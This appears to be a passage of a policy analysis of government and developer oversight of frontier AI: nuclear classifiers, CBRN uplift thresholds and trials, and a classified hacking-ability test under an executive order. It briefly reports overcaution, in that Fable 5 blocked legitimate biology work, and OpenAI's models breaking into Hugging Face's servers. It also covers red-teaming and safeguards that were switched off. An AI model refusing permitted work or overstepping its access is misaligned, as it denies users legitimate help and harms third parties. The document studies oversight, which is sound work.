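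This matters because real misuse is rare. Imagine a million conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, and the number of innocent people it flagged along with them would depend on the false-positive rate:

| True false-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
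|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 1 in 370 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The test can't distinguish between these rows. Anthropic would need a perfect score on about 30,000 benign prompts to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%. The top row is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower, because most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with nuclear physics and should be much easier to sort. But the calculation also favors the tool in one respect, since it assumes that the test prompts resembled real conversations and that the developers hadn't already tuned the classifier on similar ones. Anthropic had refined the classifier over several rounds and, according to Axios, used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

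So the test could not fully support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, as the company's experience with real users soon showed.

### False alarms on real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. The synthetic prompts had not prepared it well for such conversations.

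Anthropic corrected the mistake with another tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system reviews a group of flagged conversations together. With the added context, the system correctly identified these exchanges as harmless talk about current events. This is a sensible way to deal with the numbers in the table above. Many false alarms are acceptable from a filter that is cheap to run if a more careful check reviews what it flags, but no later step will catch a harmful conversation that the filter let through.

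Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not give a false-alarm rate. In the one success it described in detail, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude during routine tests, unaware that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test whose participants know what they are testing. But red-teamers' prompts may be blunter than those of a careful weapons engineer, and Anthropic did not report catching anyone who was actually trying to develop nuclear weapons.

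In July 2026 the company was advertising for an enforcement analyst to deal with radiological and nuclear harms, one of 32 openings aimed at preventing dangerous uses of AI, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

### Is knowledge what would-be bomb makers lack?

Many nuclear experts doubt that a chatbot's answers make much difference, because the hardest part of building a bomb is getting the material. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, accepts that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude device using information already public. For that reason, VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) treats access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Guards, fences and increasingly cyber defences protect that material.

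The centre also held workshops in 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that the experts' main concerns were theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage of a nuclear facility. By theft they mostly meant quantities of at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched form. They suggested three ways in which AI might help:

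- piecing together public information to find weak points in a facility
- planning an attack and simulating different versions of it
- deceiving or manipulating staff, including to find potential insiders

A conversation about any of these might cover truck schedules, shift patterns or a convincing email to a guard without ever mentioning how a bomb works. A classifier built to spot weapons development would probably miss much of this, though Anthropic's other safeguards might not. The Forum similarly observes that harmful knowledge is harder to isolate in this field than in biology or chemistry, and suggests that strengthening the facilities may be more useful than focusing on what the models can do.

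This is a strong argument against treating the classifier as a major barrier to nuclear terrorism, but a weaker one against testing models at all. The workshops deliberately set weapons design aside because the participants could make little progress on it without classified information. Their emphasis on material therefore comes from experience of earlier threats. Unlike NNSA, they could not measure what a frontier model can add.

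Unlike terrorists, governments that want a bomb can try to make their own nuclear material. This takes years of difficult engineering, and help with enrichment or reprocessing would address the main obstacle. Restricted Data covers that knowledge as well as bomb design. But a government can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no American company's classifier can screen its questions. Against such governments, learning early what models can do is probably more useful than monitoring Claude's traffic.

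Anthropic's own case is that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are very high. Since the classifier runs automatically and most users never mention the subject, it doesn't need to prevent many attempts to be worth having. I would put more weight on NNSA's red-teaming, though, because 

it can show whether the danger exists in the first place.

### Later models and other developers

Claude is the only model that NNSA is publicly known to have tested for nuclear risk. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the evaluations were continuing but did not list the models. Its later safety reports add little. According to its contents page, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers nuclear and radiological risks in part of one page and biological results in about ten.

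Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists chemical and biological evaluations but has no nuclear section. According to its introduction, outside groups, including unnamed government organisations, tested the model in areas that included CBRN weapons. NNSA may have been one of these organisations. The missing section may simply reflect Anthropic's revised safety policy, since the card's summary of catastrophic risks under that policy also omits nuclear weapons.

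By then the partnership was in doubt. In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department does not appear to have announced what this meant for the nuclear tests. The order could easily cover them, even though testing a model for danger is different from relying on it for government work.

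OpenAI has close ties to the same agency, for a different purpose. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine for national security research. Los Alamos National Laboratory also mentions earlier work with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning. None of this is a test of whether the models would help someone build a bomb, but having them on a classified machine removes one of the main practical obstacles to such a test.

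NNSA could also have examined models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI under those companies' agreements with CAISI, without any public announcement. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the classifier. No other developer appears to have announced that it has done so.

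## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds set by developers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model has become dangerous enough to help with biological or chemical weapons. They set the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results, though government testers may also examine the models under voluntary agreements. The government has a larger role in nuclear weapons testing, where an agency holds the secret information and helps run the tests.

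Developers define these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

### Where the companies draw the line

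The table below gives Anthropic's thresholds from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds as METR recorded them in December 2025. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
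| Anthropic CB-2 | "A well-resourced team" | Develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | Create "known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or leave the whole production process to the model | Not stated |
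| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Helping novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while helping experts could make the worst attack worse. Anthropic reserves its CB-2 threshold for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security for the model's weights and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for vetted users. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, lists this among the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do. At CB-2, Anthropic would extend the same protections to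 more kinds of use.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The expert-level threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, including "substantially accelerating existing processes". CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. A model that made a team of specialists much faster but could not replace any of them could therefore have crossed the old threshold without reaching CB-2.

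Anthropic's current thresholds leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 version covered. OpenAI's framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, while Google DeepMind's covers all four types.

Outsiders would struggle to apply any of these definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because the frameworks used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Low scores are unsurprising because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, but a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion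 would have scored 54%.

### What the companies promise to tell governments

In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. It also expected to share test details with the government if it kept such a model from the public or released it only to a few users. Anthropic's current policy contains neither provision. The closest substitute is that, at CB-2, the company would identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share this work "with policymakers".

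The change may make little practical difference as long as Anthropic gives the Commerce Department's testers its major models before release. By 2026, officials would also have learned little from a notice that a new Claude model needed extra protections, since all of Anthropic's most capable models needed them. The change matters more for a model that Anthropic never releases. The company's regular risk reports must cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than earlier ones, but no equivalent rule exists for biological risks.

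Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The condition isn't met if Google believes its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 provides for outside testers but contains no general promise to notify a government.

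California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including the thresholds, and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Both arrangements involve civilian regulators and leave companies to define the thresholds.

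### How testers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a set of questions with known answers, such as Scale AI's DualChem. A company can run one on every new model and easily compare the results. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person would ask the right questions or recognise a wrong answer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can follow up on vague replies and may find a danger that no one thought to include in a question set. But if they see only the model's answers, they can't tell how much of that help a determined person would have found online. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, regard red-teaming as good for finding weaknesses but a poor basis for deciding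 whether a model gives users in general a material advantage.

A controlled trial directly measures the advantage a model gives people. Experts grade the participants' work without knowing who had the model. Trials are slow and expensive, and a company may have released a stronger model by the time the results are in.

Every measure of uplift depends on what the tester compares the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources available in 2023. Other studies use current web search or the company's previous model. If a company treats an improvement of 10 percentage points as material and each new model adds 6 points, no model will reach the threshold when compared with its predecessor, even though the second will be 12 points above a fixed baseline.

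A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. As freely available models improve, almost any new model will look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, even if withholding it would achieve nothing. Officials need both comparisons, the fixed baseline to see how much the total danger has grown and the other to see what restricting this model would accomplish.

### Results of the trials

In an early trial, RAND, an American policy research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, experts' ratings of how viable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a big effect, and the models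 dated from the summer of 2023.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. They recruited 527 people with little training in the relevant science, and 67 experts graded the results. Each participant planned an attack in one field, playing an assigned character with a limited budget. There were three groups:

- One planned with web search, then revised the plan with the model's help.
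- One used only web search.
- One used the model from the start.

The design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Before testing, the researchers defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on some measure of plan quality, such as accuracy or likelihood of success. The improvement had to appear in both comparisons. They also made the significance test stricter to account for the number of measures, since one of many will often look significant by chance.

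| Field | Model-assisted work rated expert-level | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Not assessed | No |

The casualty estimates are the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from specialists in terrorist operations. The chemical row shows why the baseline matters. Experts rated more than two-thirds of the model-assisted work as expert-level, but the model's users did not do materially better than people with a search engine.

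A model marked "No" in the last column may still have helped. Each group had about 45 people per field, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A model that was very useful for starting a plan but useless for revising one would also have failed to meet the definition. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

Amazon then trained the model further against the radiological uses and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The only material uplift was in the radiological field, for which neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a threshold. Omitting one may be reasonable, since a radiological attack could hardly kill as many people as a pandemic, but a review limited to the thresholds in those two documents would have missed this uplift.

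Nobody in Amazon's trial carried out any part of a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' overall estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

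*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on written and computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison.

Together, the trials suggest that by 2025 models had given novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of that time, but it is weaker evidence about those of late 2026, which are far more capable and may be better at guiding someone through a failed experiment.

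### The thresholds treated as crossed in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before. The company had not established that the model crossed its novice threshold. Its policy at the time was to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it.

One reason for doubt was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as high, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, scored 42%.

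Anthropic had to notify the US government in this case, but its policy gave officials no say in the decision. The company could also change the policy without outside approval. Eight days before the launch, it amended the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

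OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Months earlier, it had described its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In August, OpenAI also rated GPT-5's reasoning model High. That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its CBRN threshold.

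These decisions were sensible because the companies could not determine before launch whether their models were dangerous, and treating a harmless model as dangerous does much less harm than treating a dangerous one as harmless. Officials contributed to the safeguards. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI later said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

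### Claude's position in 2026

Anthropic's difficult judgment is now about how much its models could help experts, rather than novices. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and accepted that, without safeguards, the model could help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

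The old policy might have led to a different answer, because its 2025 rule required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. The current policy has no such rule. It requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. As long as they judge that no model has reached CB-2, the promise to share threat information with policymakers doesn't take effect.

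Anthropic had also revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May, shortly before Mythos 5 came out. According to its version history, it did so "to better track the threat model of concern". A company should improve its definition as it learns more about a danger, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment when the company makes the change just before judging a borderline case.

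*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, criticises the CB-2 judgment for relying heavily on tests that need many hours of human work, which other researchers would find hard to repeat. The reviewers want third parties to run their own tests.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for one. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nobody had requested a review of the August 2026 report and urged the company to get one next time.

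Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, blocked so much legitimate biology that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the episode shows that crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee that the promised protections are in place everywhere.

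Anthropic still separates general from specialist access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November models share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### Do developers know enough to set the line?

A common argument for bringing in security officials, that companies lack the classified information needed to set these thresholds, is less convincing for biology than for nuclear weapons. Biology has no general equivalent of Restricted Data, and most research on dangerous pathogens is public. A company can hire virologists who may lawfully write difficult questions and recognise a dangerous answer. Some findings from past state weapons programmes remain secret, and the classified chemical and biological tests planned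 in 2024 might have used them, but a company can learn a great deal without them.

Companies know much less about attackers. To apply CB-2, Anthropic has to judge what currently stops a well-funded team from developing a new weapon, and which teams are realistic threats. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group has money but no microbiologist, or that it has already solved a problem the company considers a decisive obstacle. Gupta and colleagues had to base their standard for a reliable attack plan on known past attempts, so it doesn't account for any that remained secret.

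The companies have their own evidence in their users' conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company can see what such people asked, but an intelligence service is much better placed to find out who employs them and whether they have a laboratory.

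Outside scientists can't do much to check developers' thresholds now. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which the company treated as sensitive and planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which no company's model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These limits weaken the usual objection to involving the agencies more deeply, which is that outside scientists cannot check a secret threshold, so few people could notice if officials set it in the wrong place.

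Even a vague public threshold has some value, because critics can see when it changes. If the thresholds had been in a classified document, nobody outside the government and the company could have noticed the missing notification clause or the revised CB-2 definition.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the decision rule and keeping the test material secret. Gupta and colleagues published who their participants were, what they compared the model with and how large an improvement would count, without printing the attack plans. Scientists can criticise those choices. Officials with clearance could check the hidden parts, such as whether the imagined attacker is realistic, and tell the company that an assumption is wrong without revealing how they know. NNSA did something similar when it checked the labels on Anthropic's invented nuclear conversations. But officials can correct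 a mistaken judgment only if they hear about it in time, and Anthropic no longer promises to tell them its judgments about models it keeps inside the company.

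## Executive Order 14409 and the classified test of hacking ability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and withheld it from general release, AI companies decided for themselves when a model was dangerously good at hacking, as they still do for biological weapons. Two months later, President Trump told the director of the NSA to set the government's threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

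### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The administration had mostly left AI companies alone. Its only significant action against one had been to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk during the dispute over military uses of Claude, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale, and names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

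The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Gizmodo, described growing concern that such models could also help people develop biological weapons. But Anthropic had just demonstrated the hacking danger, and the government could act on it quickly by repairing weak software before attackers had similar tools. The NSA was also ready to test models' hacking ability. It breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it employs people who can tell a working attack from a plausible-looking failure. No single agency has that kind of practical experience with biological weapons.

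An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The White House postponed the signing, and on 2 June Trump signed a version that gave it 30 days, without a ceremony. The White House wrote on social media that day, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," PBS reported. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen.

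### Section 3 step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. They had to consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking. A model above the test's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is above the threshold without learning which tasks put it there.

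The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. The order does not require consultation with Commerce or the Treasury, though both helped design the test. It is also unclear about what the director determines. In the Federal Register text, "such a determination" follows a clause about where to set the threshold. Read literally, the director sets the threshold, and the order does not specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both decisions, as do most other commentators.

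A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, which comes before the public release that press reports often describe as the end of the period. The order doesn't define access, so officials might get anything from an interface to a full copy of the weights.

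The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to protect critical infrastructure. A separate section, on defending American networks, names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order gives no criteria for choosing among them.

To protect companies' secrets, the order requires that access come with suitable terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The terms on use may matter most to a company that fears the NSA will keep the model for its own operations, but the order sets no limit on use and leaves the terms to the framework. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive model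 details and threat data could become a target, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

Section 3 says that officials may not read it as authorising compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two Anthropic models ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly labelled its model would have to find another law to sue under.

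### What a test of hacking ability can measure

The NSA's test is classified, but public tests suggest what it might contain. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that the British and American institutes ran on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. The lowest steps include crashing the program. The top step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that step. The most capable American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

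The other test is a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Which models cross the threshold would depend heavily on the task chosen. Kimi K3 would cross a threshold set at one complete attack on the simulated network, as would four closed models already on the market, but it would fall short of one set at arbitrary code execution in V8. Neither test establishes how a model would perform against a real company, since the simulated network has no defenders and triggering its alarms has no consequences.

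A classified test could avoid some of these problems. The NSA can use unpublished flaws, which cannot have appeared in a model's training data, and can copy the kinds of systems it most wants to protect. But outside researchers can't point out a badly chosen task in a classified test. By contrast, they could criticise the institutes for estimating Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, because the report disclosed this.

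### One model's calendar

Suppose a company is preparing a model called Harrier. The model, its dates and its four weeks with trusted partners are invented, but the sequence of steps follows the executive order.

| Date | What happens | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The company asks whether Harrier is covered | Nothing; asking is voluntary |
| 12 October | The NSA's director finds that it is | No deadline for an answer |
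| 15 October | Officials get access | At most 30 days |
| 14 November | Trusted partners get access | Company and government choose them together |
| 12 December | General release | No minimum wait |

Harrier takes 72 days to go from the first question to general release, and the government has access for 30 of them. The order doesn't limit how long the rest can take. If the NSA took two months to run its test, the company could wait or go ahead.

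Under the 90-day draft, with everything else unchanged, trusted partners would have received Harrier on 13 January and the public on 10 February. If model performance doubles as quickly as Rosen and Covino estimate, the draft would have kept Harrier with the government for about three-quarters of the doubling time.

It also matters which release the 30 days are counted back from. If the period ended at general release, as many press reports say, officials would get Harrier on 12 November, only two days before the trusted partners, and would have almost no time to repair government systems first.

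If the testers found something alarming on the last day, the order would give them no power to extend the review. They would have to persuade the company to wait or use another law, such as export controls. If the company kept Harrier for its own staff and never planned to release it, there would be no release date from which to count back the 30 days.

### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. The companies at the meeting agreed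 to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

What the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended such briefings. They told Axios that:

- a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, though the framework clearly defines neither of the last two
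- officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, carry out the review
- the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them
- employees have limited access to a model during the 30 days

Axios did not specify whose employees the limit covers. Nolan thinks it may apply to the developer's staff. That would be a much bigger demand than anything in the order, because it would interrupt work on the next model. If the limit applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary security precaution.

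Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, but the company has little time to fix a serious problem.

Some of this cooperation began before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early, according to Forlini.

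**Open-weight models.** The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework leaves out open ones and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is partly because Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and a voluntary American process has little to offer those companies. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

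That explains why the framework can't reach Moonshot or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but not why an American developer shouldn't submit an open-weight model before publishing it. Early review arguably matters more for such a model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Open-weight developers are divided over the exclusion. Nolan reports that it removes some regulatory obstacles for companies that are catching up, but that others fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

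The government can still test an open model without its developer's help. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot put the model online and four days before the company was due to publish the weights. That is late for a warning, but many defenders would otherwise have been warned even later.

The government did not publish the framework, although the order required secrecy only for the benchmark. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. That explains why the government was free to withhold the text, but not why it chose to. The White House declined to comment when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the decision. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

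Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary scheme because companies that weren't invited to the briefings can't easily agree to terms they haven't seen. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

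### The lawsuit and the withheld records

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the legal basis for the programme, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

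The complaint argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why they were left out. It also compares the programme with the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but developers trying to prevent another such attack still could not tell whether the government's review tested for it.

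The first records arrived in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the 132 pages were almost entirely redacted. The pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

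The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions that agreement. Despite it, the government refused on 30 October to release anything more. It had found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld all of them in full. It supplied an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

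| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; another statute; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

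The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. It covers only properly classified records, but the official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. The letter now says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The government may have classified the framework after someone requested it, which agencies are allowed to do, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

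The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious how the act covers a framework that officials wrote themselves. The argument for withholding the messages is stronger. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted, which a competitor could use. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also interest foreign spies.

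Even so, the index discloses more about the programme than the 132 redacted pages did. The messages concern early access to "a covered model", so by mid-September the government had treated at least one model as covered. The first message came five weeks before the finished framework. Around then, the government was letting selected partners use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, and Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI had agreed to limit new models to vetted partners. The early messages probably concern Anthropic or OpenAI.

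The reliance on customer lists also suggests that developers propose most of the partners. If so, a rural hospital that buys nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI may have little chance of being considered, even though the order was meant to help rural hospitals.

The government identified the draft order as its record on the legal authority for the framework. It was also the government's only record on the authority for GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July. The index lists no records on the terms for joining the clearinghouse. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions yet.

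### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while agencies put the order into effect. The newspaper counted the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Gizmodo's summary, others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and helping other agencies.

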